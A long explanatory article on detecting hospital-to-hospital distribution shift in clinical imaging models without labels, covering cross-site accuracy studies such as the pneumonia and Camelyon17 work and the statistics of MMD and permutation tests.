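# Monitoring clinical imaging models for hospital-to-hospital distribution shift without labels

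## Background: scans, hospitals and monitoring without labels

A clinical imaging model is a program that takes a medical image, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a digitised tissue slide, and returns a probability of disease. Developers build it from images collected in the past at one or a few hospitals, and other hospitals then use it on their own patients. The patients, scanners and staff working habits at these hospitals may differ from those where the original images were collected. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift. It can make a model less accurate without any visible fault, because the model still returns a probability for every image. Hospitals can check accuracy directly by comparing the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses, but they often do not have them. Monitoring without labels uses the images instead. Software compares new scans with scans from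 the conditions in which the model worked, and raises an alarm when the two groups differ.

### From training to a new hospital

Developers of a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays might start with several years of X-rays from two hospitals, each paired with a label, which is the correct answer (pneumonia or no pneumonia). They then split the X-rays into training, validation and test sets, a routine that Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) describe in *Causality matters in medical imaging*. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to monitor the fitting and stop before the model starts to memorise individual X-rays. They hold back the test set until training is over, then use it to estimate the model's accuracy on new patients. This estimate tends to become too high because developers reuse the same test images over many rounds of work, and what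 they learn from those images influences the design.

Clinicians, however, use "validation" to mean checking the finished model before anyone relies on it. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) calls this check "day 0" validation, in which clinicians evaluate the model against a reference set. Some hospitals add a silent period. In the system described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026), every model goes through silent-mode validation before its results appear on the clinical display.

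Now a third hospital installs the pneumonia model, whose accuracy figures all come from the first two. Castro and colleagues point out that such figures carry over only if the new data resemble the old, and that images arrive without labels after deployment, which makes the model's performance difficult or impossible to assess. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in their review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, separate differences between hospitals from changes within a single hospital over the years, as its population ages and its equipment wears out. The statistical comparison is the same in both cases, but a new hospital has no earlier period of its own in which the model worked well, so the standard of comparison has to come from somewhere else.

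### Labels and why they come late

The most trustworthy labels come from a test that does not depend on the image, such as a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope. But only some patients get one. For example, Castro and colleagues note that doctors biopsy a pigmented skin lesion only if it looks suspicious. Lesions that look harmless get no biopsy label, including any cancers the doctors overlooked.

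If a patient has no biopsy, her mammogram counts as healthy if no cancer is found within a chosen follow-up period. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* uses periods of 12, 24, 36 or 48 months. A woman whose cancer is found after 30 months is a healthy case under the 12-month rule and a cancer case under the 36-month rule. A hospital that installed a mammography model today would therefore wait between one and four years for these labels.

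Expert reading is faster, but experts have little time to spare. For *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service*, six radiologists each read every slice of 229 CT examinations. Two senior readers set the final answer by consensus, and an adjudicator decided the cases they could not agree on. Other projects combine expert reading with patient records and tissue results. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography*, two radiologists had to agree on each case using the patient's records, including any biopsy from the following 12 months, and tissue results had to confirm every malignant case.

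Sometimes the label never comes. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* covers 37 cases; most had no biopsy result, and 15 had no follow-up after the first scan. The researchers relied on expert judgement of the scans instead, which is common. But if the expert labels the same image that the model received, the accuracy figure measures how often the model agrees with the expert, not how often it is right about the disease, as *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* explains for dental X-rays.

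A cheaper way to get labels is to extract them from radiologists' written reports with software. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, warn that a shift may degrade these labels too. Earlier work found more negative language in the clinical notes of obese patients, so an increase in such patients could make the automatic labels less accurate just when the hospital needs them to check the model.

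### Four kinds of shift

In covariate shift, a model's inputs (its covariates, here the images) change while the relation between image and diagnosis stays the same. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained on elderly patients and then used on younger ones, with the same diagnostic rules. An X-ray with a given appearance should still get the same label, but more of the X-rays are of kinds that were rare in training. Castro and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees the model's performance on types of image that were absent from the training set.

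Acquisition shift is covariate shift caused by how staff and machines produce the image, including the scanner, protocol, tissue staining and image-processing software. Castro and colleagues imagine a team that develops a brain-tumour model on a high-resolution 3-tesla research MRI scanner and sends it to clinics with conventional 1.5-tesla machines. According to *RadEdit* (2023), resolution, contrast, patient position and markings on the image can all change even if the patients are identical. Calling this covariate shift is an approximation, because the weaker scanner may blur a small tumour until it looks like healthy tissue, which makes a healthy-looking image weaker evidence that the patient has no tumour.

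In prevalence shift, the share of patients with the disease changes. *A Review of Causality for Learning Algorithms in Medical Image Analysis* (2022) gives the example of lung nodules, which are more common in polluted cities than in the countryside. Under Castro and colleagues' definition, diseased lungs look the same in both places, and so do healthy ones. But a faint shadow that was probably harmless in a rural hospital is more likely to be a nodule in the city, so a model calibrated for rural patients will underestimate the probability of a nodule in urban ones.

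Concept shift means that the same image should now receive a different label. Castro and colleagues, who call it annotation shift, describe an international project in which health centres use slightly different grading scales, or in which trainees grade the scans at one centre and senior radiologists grade them at another. The scans themselves may be identical, so a monitor that compares only images cannot detect a pure concept shift. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports the same limit for risk-decision systems outside medicine.

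A real change of hospital usually involves several of these shifts at once. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) includes one collection of skin photographs from clinics in the United States and another from Australia and New Zealand, which differ in technology, demographics, disease prevalence and season. Telling the shifts apart is useful because they need different remedies. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) note that a light adjustment of the model's output probabilities can often correct a prevalence shift but may do serious damage if the real cause is a new scanner.

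### The parts of a monitor

A label-free monitor starts from a reference set, a collection of images from the conditions under which clinicians validated the model. For the pneumonia model, these would be X-rays from the two original hospitals. The reference set determines what the monitor treats as normal. If it leaves out X-rays from portable machines, even though the model also worked well on them, portable X-rays from the new hospital may set off false alarms.

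Raw images are too large to compare directly. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, a guide to a software library for this kind of monitoring, gives the example of a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, which already consists of 40,000 numbers. So a neural network called an encoder first turns each image into a much shorter list of numbers, called its feature vector.

The encoder often comes from an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the image into the short list, and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of it from the list alone. Training adjusts both networks to bring the rebuilt image closer to the original. Since the list is too short to hold every pixel, the encoder keeps whatever helps most in rebuilding the image, which for a chest X-ray probably includes the outline of the body and the overall brightness. Training requires no diagnoses, so it can use any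 archive of unlabelled scans, but it also doesn't favour the small details on which a diagnosis may depend. The monitor uses only the encoder; the one in Kore and colleagues' experiments turns each chest X-ray into 512 numbers. A monitor can instead use a self-supervised encoder, which also learns without diagnostic labels, usually by recognising altered versions of the same image.

Engineers should not train the encoder on the reference set, because an encoder that overfits those images can make any new batch look different. Seldon therefore recommends two separate sets of images from the same source, one for training and one for reference.

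The test window is the most recent batch of incoming images, such as the last 500 X-rays at the new hospital. A large window makes small changes easier to detect, but a small hospital may need months to fill it. The encoder converts the images in the window to feature vectors, and software then computes a distance, a single number for how far these vectors lie, as a group, from those in the reference set. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

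That distance is almost never zero, because even two batches of patients from the same hospital in consecutive weeks differ by chance. The monitor therefore needs a threshold above which the distance counts as a real change. The threshold determines how often the monitor raises a false alarm.

An alarm applies to the whole batch of images. In their survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) distinguish detecting a changed batch from detecting single odd images, such as a hand X-ray sent to the chest model by mistake. The hand X-ray only requires setting aside one result, whereas a changed batch is a reason to doubt the model itself.

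The last part is a person who responds to the alarm. Kore and colleagues list the options as re-evaluating, retraining, retiring or replacing the model, or taking it offline. They see the alarm mainly as a trigger for labelling, so that the hospital pays experts to label a fresh sample only when the images have changed. Before that, someone can check for a simple explanation, such as a new scanner setting or a misdirected stream of images.

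### Image features and model outputs

The monitor described so far is feature-based, since it compares feature vectors of images. Output-based monitoring drops the separate encoder and compares the deployed model's own predictions. It represents each image as a short list of numbers, one for each disease the model predicts (14 in Kore and colleagues' case). If the pneumonia model gave a high probability to one X-ray in ten at the original hospitals but to one in four at the new one, an output-based monitor can raise an alarm.

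Feature-based and output-based monitors can give different results. A feature-based monitor may respond to a change in the images that has no effect on the predictions. An output-based monitor ignores such changes, but it also misses a new scanner that leaves the overall spread of predictions the same, even if the predictions for individual patients have moved up or down. An output-based alarm also doesn't identify its cause because, as Roschewitz and colleagues observe, a change in image appearance can alter the predictions in much the same way as a real rise in disease. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), which concerns a model for tissue slides, treats the two approaches as complementary for similar reasons. It presents the comparison of images as an early warning and the model's confidence as a closer guide to its reliability.

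### Three questions about an alarm

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether the images changed, whether the change affected the model's outputs, and whether the diagnoses got worse. They argue that the common interpretation of a drift alarm, that the model has got worse, conflates these three questions.

Suppose the new hospital's software prints the date in a corner of every X-ray, and the pneumonia model ignores that corner. A feature-based monitor may well raise an alarm because the images have changed, even though the model's outputs and the diagnoses have not.

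Suppose a new scanner makes all lungs look slightly whiter, and the model's pneumonia probability rises a little for every patient without changing how they rank. The outputs have changed, but whether the model is worse depends on the measure. The AUROC, a common measure, is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient above a random healthy one, so it stays the same if the ranking does. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, may well get worse. If the hospital acts on every probability above a fixed cut-off, the number of false alarms for individual patients may well rise too.

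In a concept shift, the correct answers change even if the inputs don't. If the hospital adopts a narrower definition of pneumonia, the X-rays and the model's outputs stay the same, but more of those outputs are now wrong. Neither a feature-based nor an output-based monitor would raise an alert. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review that extends well beyond medicine, makes the same general point that inputs can change without hurting performance and that a model isn't necessarily correct just because its inputs are stable.

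The evidence for the three answers also becomes available at different times. Feature vectors and outputs are available as soon as the test window is full, but answering the third question requires waiting for labels or relying on an estimate. Badea and colleagues therefore recommend three layers of monitoring, one for the images, one for the likely effect on the model's task and one for delayed labels. They advise against combining the layers' results by vote, because the layers measure different things. They use "harm" to mean only that a performance measure chosen in advance has worsened. This doesn't necessarily mean that a patient suffers, since a radiologist may read the same X-ray and overrule the model.

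## Cross-hospital studies: how much accuracy falls at a new site, and why

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital only if they have labels from that hospital. They train the model at one or more hospitals, then test it on other patients from the same hospitals (the internal test) and on patients from a different hospital (the external test). These studies show how large the losses can be and what may cause them, but they use archived images, so they don't protect patients at a hospital that has no labels yet.

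### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) published an early study of this kind, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained one neural network on the NIH X-rays, one on the Mount Sinai X-rays and one on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each network on each test set.

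| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The NIH network fell from 0.750 on its own patients to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Neither network did significantly worse in Indiana than at its own hospital, but only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays had a pneumonia label, so the Indiana figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the NIH network there runs from 0.644 to 0.807, which is consistent with a large fall or a modest gain. The network trained on both hospitals dropped from 0.931 on its internal test to 0.815 in Indiana. Three of the five comparisons between internal and external tests showed a significant loss.

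### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

The 0.931 is odd because the same network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. The likely reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random diseased X-ray above a random healthy one. In the pooled data, more than nine in ten diseased X-rays come from Mount Sinai and about four in five healthy ones come from NIH, so a model can rank most pairs correctly by giving every Mount Sinai X-ray a higher score. Zech and colleagues tried this with a trivial model that ignored the image and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861.

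A network can use this shortcut only if the image reveals the hospital. To check, Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test X-rays, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and about 96% of those from Indiana. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray to mark left and right, but covering it probably wouldn't have hidden the hospital. The researchers divided 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions each, and on average 73% of the regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

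This shows that the information is in the image, but not that a pneumonia network uses it. To test that, the researchers built five training groups of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and 5% pneumonia overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the internal score rose to 0.899 while the Indiana score was 0.641. The shortcut thus made the network look better on internal data, which is where developers usually test. The Indiana scores rest on very few pneumonia cases, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 could partly be chance, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is much too large to be explained that way.

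Data collection can make the problem worse. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) warns about public datasets in which the COVID-19 scans come from one source and the healthy scans from another. A network can then tell them apart by recognising the source, without learning anything about the disease. The same paper cites a COVID-19 CT model whose accuracy fell from 87.68% to 56.16% on another dataset, although the drop alone doesn't identify the cause.

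Testing a model at another hospital does not catch every shortcut. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung and which often appear in NIH X-rays labelled with that condition. A network that had learned to detect the tube might do well at every hospital that uses chest tubes, yet miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have no tube.

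### Five hospitals in Camelyon17

The three hospital systems in the pneumonia study differed in almost everything, including how they assigned labels. The Camelyon17 benchmark keeps more of this fixed. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) includes a version of it among ten datasets for testing models under distribution shift. The model receives a 96-by-96-pixel patch from a slide of lymph-node tissue and has to decide whether the central 32 by 32 pixels contain any breast cancer that has spread to the lymph node. The labels come from tumour outlines that pathologists drew by hand.

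The slides come from five hospitals in the Netherlands, ten from each. Koh and colleagues split them as follows.

| Use | Hospitals | Slides | Patches | Baseline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 | not reported |
| Internal validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2% |
| External validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9% |
| External test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3% |

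Secondary accounts sometimes give a different count. Seldon's *Online drift detection for Camelyon17 medical imaging dataset*, which demonstrates a drift monitor on these images, leaves out the validation hospital and describes the test images as coming from a new fourth hospital. *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) counts five Dutch centres.

The baseline is a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, which Koh and colleagues trained from scratch ten times with different random seeds. The table shows accuracies averaged over the ten runs. Half the patches in each set contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%. The network's margin over guessing fell by more than half, from 43 points (93.2% accuracy) to 20 points (70.3%).

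An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests that much of the loss at the fifth hospital came from unfamiliar images rather than from tumours that were harder to classify. They moved one of the hospital's ten slides, which held about 6% of its patches, into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%.

The size of the loss is a poor guide to what a typical hospital should expect. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive, and they included datasets in WILDS only if accuracy dropped substantially. The 93.2% is also probably a little high, because those patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. At the fourth hospital, the loss was about 8 points, compared with 23 at the fifth. The 8-point loss may be slightly understated, since the researchers used the fourth hospital to decide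 when to stop training.

Accuracy at the fifth hospital also varied across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, although the runs used the same data and settings. Networks with similar accuracy at the fourth hospital could differ widely at the fifth, and Koh and colleagues found no reliable way to use the training and validation data to pick the networks that would do well there. A developer who trains one network and checks it at one outside hospital may therefore still badly misjudge its accuracy at the next.

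### Newer results on the same hospitals

Better training can close most of the gap on this benchmark. Koh and colleagues tried three general methods for making a network less dependent on the hospital, but all three scored between 59.5% and 68.4% at the fifth hospital, below the plain baseline's 70.3%. Methods designed for tissue slides have done better. Some alter the colours of the training images at random, so that the network can't rely on one laboratory's stain. Wizwand's *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*, a web page that collects published results, lists a method with targeted alterations at 92.1% and a self-supervised network at 95.44%, both from 2024. However, researchers have been able to test against this same hospital for years, and methods that score well there may not work on the colours of a sixth hospital's slides.

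Another idea is to let the deployed model adjust itself to the new hospital using unlabelled images. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, compared sixteen such methods with leaving the model alone. They tested five networks on the five Camelyon17 hospitals and on a second dataset, of colorectal tissue. On average, thirteen of the methods changed the AUROC by 0.002 or less, and the other three lowered it, in one case by 0.134. In 54 of the 2,958 runs, the AUROC barely changed but the model's probabilities became clearly less trustworthy. A hospital without the labels used in the study could not see this, so automatic adjustment doesn't remove the need for monitoring.

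### Hospital signatures in pathology foundation models

Many developers now start from a pathology foundation model instead of training a network from scratch. This is a large encoder trained on a huge archive of tissue slides, usually without diagnostic labels. Training on so many slides might make the encoder's output depend little on where each slide came from.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tests how strongly the medical centre affects the features that ten models produce. It turns each image patch into a feature vector, finds the patches with the most similar vectors, and checks whether these neighbours share the patch's cancer type or its medical centre. In all ten models, patches from the same centre lay close together. In nine of them, the centre had more influence than the cancer type on which patches were among the 200 nearest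 neighbours. The paper's robustness index compares the two influences among the 50 nearest neighbours, and a value above one means that cancer type matters more. Only Virchow2 scored above one.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) extends the test using PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres. The paper attributes the signatures to differences in staining, scanners, surgical technique and laboratory protocol. It describes fine-tuning ten foundation models to make them more robust to these differences, so the problem persists in newer models.

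A classifier built on these features can still diagnose correctly despite the hospital signature, because it can ignore the numbers that identify the hospital and use only those that identify the tumour. The signature becomes dangerous when hospital and disease are correlated in the training data, as they were for the pneumonia network. It should also make a new hospital easy for a feature-based monitor to detect, whether or not the classifier still works there.

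### Stains, scanners and software

Pathology laboratories stain tissue with dyes, and the resulting colours vary with the laboratory's procedure. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation between the Camelyon17 hospitals. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* reports that the scanners differ too, with three of the five hospitals sharing one type and the other two each using a different one. At those two hospitals, comparing accuracies alone can't separate the effect of the scanner from that of other local differences.

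Processing software can change images as much as a scanner does. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable X-rays came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Zech and colleagues inspected the images to find out why. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency X-rays with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The researchers had not known this before they trained the network. They suspect that less visible differences, such as image compression, may also help a network recognise a site. The section on live clinical use describes a mammography case involving software.

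These departments also had different rates of pneumonia, 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department. A network built for a single hospital could therefore learn to treat the look of the ward X-rays as a sign of pneumonia. If the hospital changed its machines or its archive settings, the network might lose accuracy even if the patients stayed the same.

### Patient mix

Hospitals treat different kinds of patients. The average patient in the Mount Sinai data was 63 years old, compared with 47 at NIH and 50 in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All the Indiana patients were outpatients. Training data drawn mainly from very ill people includes few of the mild cases that an outpatient clinic sends for an X-ray, and mild pneumonia is probably harder to see.

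In discussing tissue slides, Koh and colleagues mention that some hospitals see older or sicker patients and that some cancer types are more common in some places than in others. A model may then do well on average while failing on a cancer type that was rare in its training data. This failure won't show in the average until the model moves to a hospital where that type is common.

### Prevalence

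A drop in prevalence can make a model's positive results much less reliable, even if its sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag) stay the same. Suppose both are 90%.

At a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 100 of every 1,000 patients are ill and 900 are healthy. The model flags 90 of the ill patients and mistakenly flags 90 of the healthy ones, so half of its positive results are correct.

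At a hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, 20 of every 1,000 patients are ill and 980 are healthy. The model flags 18 of the ill patients and 98 of the healthy ones, so only 18 of its 116 positive results, about 16%, are correct.

In general, if p is the prevalence, the share of positive results that are right (the positive predictive value) is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)].

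The model's overall accuracy is 90% at both hospitals, and its AUROC should not change either, so a study that reported only these two measures would find no loss. But clinicians at the second hospital would quickly notice one because more than five in six alerts would be false.

The Mount Sinai pneumonia network is a real example. Zech and colleagues set its cut-off separately at each hospital so that it caught about 95% of pneumonia cases. At Mount Sinai, 48.2% of its positive results were correct, but at NIH only 1.4% were. Most of this fall was due to the lower prevalence at NIH, which was 1.2%. Specificity also fell, from 43.2% to 17.5%, but by the formula, only about 2% of positive results at NIH would have been correct even if it had stayed at 43.2%.

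### Labelling practice

Some of the difference in prevalence came from how the X-rays were labelled. In Indiana, people read the radiologists' reports and assigned the labels by hand. Software with handwritten rules produced the NIH labels. For Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained software on 405 reports they had labelled themselves. This software counted an X-ray as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The same report might have been labelled negative elsewhere. The Mount Sinai network may therefore have lost accuracy at NIH partly because it was predicting something slightly different from what the NIH labels recorded.

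Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, compares transfers in which the definition of a positive case stays the same with transfers in which it changes. Koyun builds simple classifiers on the features of eight foundation models and varies the number of training labels. The main measure is calibration error, the gap between a classifier's predicted probabilities and how often the condition is present.

To test transfer with a fixed definition, Koyun trained classifiers at one of the five Camelyon17 hospitals and tested them at another, in all 20 possible combinations. More training labels generally improved calibration at the new hospital. The other transfers were much more extreme. In one of them, Koyun trained classifiers to tell two kinds of colorectal polyp apart and then applied them to lymph-node tumours. Extra training labels made these classifiers more confident in a distinction that didn't apply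 to the tumours, and for four large models the calibration error rose from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49 as the number of labels grew.

No hospital would make that particular mistake, and the result can't be put down to labelling alone, because the tissue and the scanner changed along with the definition. Koyun found that extra labels usually made calibration worse when the classifier ranked the new cases with an AUROC below roughly 0.85, and rarely did when the AUROC was higher. But a hospital needs its own labels to find out whether its classifier is above or below that threshold.

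### How often accuracy falls

These studies show that large losses happen, but not how often, because nobody picked the models or the hospitals at random. Koh and colleagues looked for datasets with large drops and left out several real shifts that caused little or no loss. Even a single model's performance can vary a lot between sites. Zech and colleagues cite a study of networks for eye disease whose AUROC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across outside hospitals. They also point out that an external score can be higher than an internal one, for instance if the outside hospital chose clear cases and labelled them carefully.

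Accuracy can also fall on a new dataset from the same hospital. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, collected over different but overlapping periods. The AUROC was 0.76 on the set used to develop the model and 0.67 on the other. This drop of 0.09 is slightly larger than the Mount Sinai network's drop at NIH. Studies that compare only two or three sites may therefore attribute to the hospital a loss that would have occurred with any new group of patients.

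Studies usually cover few sites because labels are expensive. Only 50 of the 1,000 slides in the full Camelyon17 collection have tumour outlines. The collection covers five hospitals, and *Evidence Field for Histopathology* notes that tests on these hospitals take place within a single dataset. Such tests therefore can't show how a model would do on slides that another project had collected and labelled in its own way.

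## Theory: how unlabelled images become an alarm, and what the alarm cannot prove

Without labels, a monitor can only compare the feature vectors of the reference set with those of the test window. Deciding whether the two sets come from the same distribution is the two-sample problem in statistics. It requires a measure of distance between the sets and a way to tell how large a distance can arise by chance.

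### Maximum mean discrepancy

Suppose an engineer wants a formula that gives every feature vector a score, high for images from the original hospitals and low for images from the new one. If all the hospitals produce the same kind of images, no formula can do this, and the average scores of the two sets will differ only by chance. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, turn this idea into a distance. Their maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap in average score that any formula f from a chosen family F can achieve:

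MMD(F, p, q) = max over f in F of [average of f under p − average of f under q]

Here p is the distribution of the reference vectors and q is the distribution of the new ones. The family must be rich enough to reveal any difference between p and q, but it must exclude very irregular formulas. Otherwise, a formula could score exactly the reference images high and everything else low, producing a large gap between any two batches.

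Gretton and colleagues build the family from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that measures how similar two feature vectors are. With this choice, nobody has to search for the best formula, because the squared MMD depends only on average similarities. For m reference vectors x and n new vectors y, the estimate is

MMD² ≈ 1/[m(m − 1)] · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + 1/[n(n − 1)] · Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − 2/(mn) · Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where the first two sums leave out the pairs with i = j. The x-with-x term is the average similarity between two different reference images, and the y-with-y term is the same average for the new images. The last term is twice the average similarity between a reference image and a new one. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes these as within-sample and between-sample averages. If nothing has changed, a new image resembles a reference image about as much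 as two reference images resemble each other, and the terms roughly cancel. If the new images form a cluster of their own, the between-sample average drops and the estimate rises.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repeated samples it averages out to the true squared MMD. It leaves out the similarity of each image to itself, because including it would push the result upwards. As a result, the estimate can be negative, even though a true squared distance is never negative.

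The usual kernel is the Gaussian kernel,

k(a, b) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the straight-line distance between the two vectors and σ, the bandwidth, sets the scale. Two identical vectors have a similarity of 1, vectors one bandwidth apart have 0.61, and vectors three bandwidths apart have 0.01. Gretton and colleagues show that with this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Some simpler kernels lack this property. A polynomial kernel of degree two, for example, cannot separate two distributions that share the same mean and variance but differ in shape.

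This guarantee covers only the feature vectors. Many different images can produce the same vector, so the images could change while the vectors stay the same. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, suspect that this is very unlikely unless someone makes the change on purpose. That may be too optimistic for an encoder that discards small details, since a change confined to small lesions could barely affect the vectors.

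The bandwidth σ determines which images count as similar. If σ is tiny, no two images do, and all three averages are close to zero. If σ is huge, all images look almost identical, and the test compares little more than the average value of each feature. Engineers therefore often use the median heuristic, which sets σ to the median distance between pairs of vectors. Garreau, Jitkrittum and Kanagawa (2017), in *Large sample analysis of the median heuristic*, call it a safe choice in many circumstances but note that there is little theory explaining why it works. *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) partly explains why it is a reasonable default, by showing that the heuristic produces a bandwidth at the edge of the range covered by the paper's main theorem.

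Engineers can also train a kernel to detect as many differences as possible. Roschewitz and colleagues use the plain Gaussian kernel instead, because engineers would have to train a new kernel for every batch of images.

### A worked example with four images

Suppose the encoder turns each image into a single number. The two reference images have values 0 and 1, and the two new images have values 2 and 3. The median distance between reference images is 1, so σ = 1 and the kernel is exp(−d²/2). Similarity is 0.607 at a distance of 1, 0.135 at a distance of 2, and 0.011 at a distance of 3.

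The similarity within each pair is 0.607. The four similarities between a reference image and a new one are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is therefore

MMD² ≈ 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222 ≈ 0.77.

This number means little by itself, because its size depends on the kernel and on how much images vary. If the new hospital's images are no different from the old ones, chance determines which two of the four values are labelled "new". A permutation test therefore recomputes MMD² for every way of splitting the values into two pairs and compares the real split with the others. Four values allow only three such splits.

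| Split | Similarity within each pair | Average similarity between pairs | MMD² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2, 3 (the real one) | 0.607 and 0.607 | 0.222 | 0.77 |
| 0, 2 and 1, 3 | 0.135 and 0.135 | 0.458 | −0.64 |
| 0, 3 and 1, 2 | 0.011 and 0.607 | 0.371 | −0.12 |

The p-value is the share of splits, including the real one, with an MMD² at least as large as the real split's. The real split has the largest MMD² of the three, so the p-value is 1/3, the lowest possible value with three splits. Even if the new values were 1,000 and 1,001, it would still be 1/3, far above the usual threshold of 0.05.

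With three images in each group there are 10 splits, so the p-value can't fall below 0.1. With four in each group there are 35, and it can drop below 0.05, to about 0.03. A real reference set is large enough to remove this obstacle, since two new images and 1,000 reference images allow 501,501 splits. But a small window still limits the test. Two ordinary images from the original hospitals will often be unusual by chance, so many shuffled splits also produce large distances, and the test can detect only a drastic change.

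Software can't try every split of a large dataset, so it usually tries a random selection. With 999 random splits plus the real one, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

Monitors nearly always compare a large reference set with a much smaller window. According to *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025), many existing methods, especially those for choosing a kernel, assume that the two sets are the same size. Engineers who follow those methods may have to discard reference images and lose sensitivity. The paper extends the theory to sets of unequal size.

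### Tests without a fixed kernel

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one feature at a time. For every possible value of the feature, it calculates the share of reference images at or below that value and the share of new images at or below it. Its result is the largest gap between the two shares. In the four-image example, both reference images have values at or below 1 and neither new image does, so the gap is 100 percentage points, the maximum.

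A feature vector needs one such test per feature, and every test adds another chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features and a threshold of 0.05 for each, at least one test would raise a false alarm about 81% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of features, so an alarm requires at least one p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Rabanser and colleagues use it because it works however the features depend on each other.

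Seldon warns that if the features are correlated, the correction may make the false-alarm rate far lower than intended, up to 32 times lower in this example, and the test may then miss real changes. Testing features separately also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose bright images had high contrast at the original hospitals but have low contrast at the new one. If the distributions of brightness and contrast are each unchanged, neither test will detect the difference. MMD compares whole vectors, so it can detect this kind of change.

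Another option is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure for two groups of equal size. They label each image by its group, shuffle the images, and split them into a training set and a test set. They train the classifier on the training set and measure its accuracy on the test set. If the groups don't differ, the classifier can only guess, and its number of correct answers is distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses.

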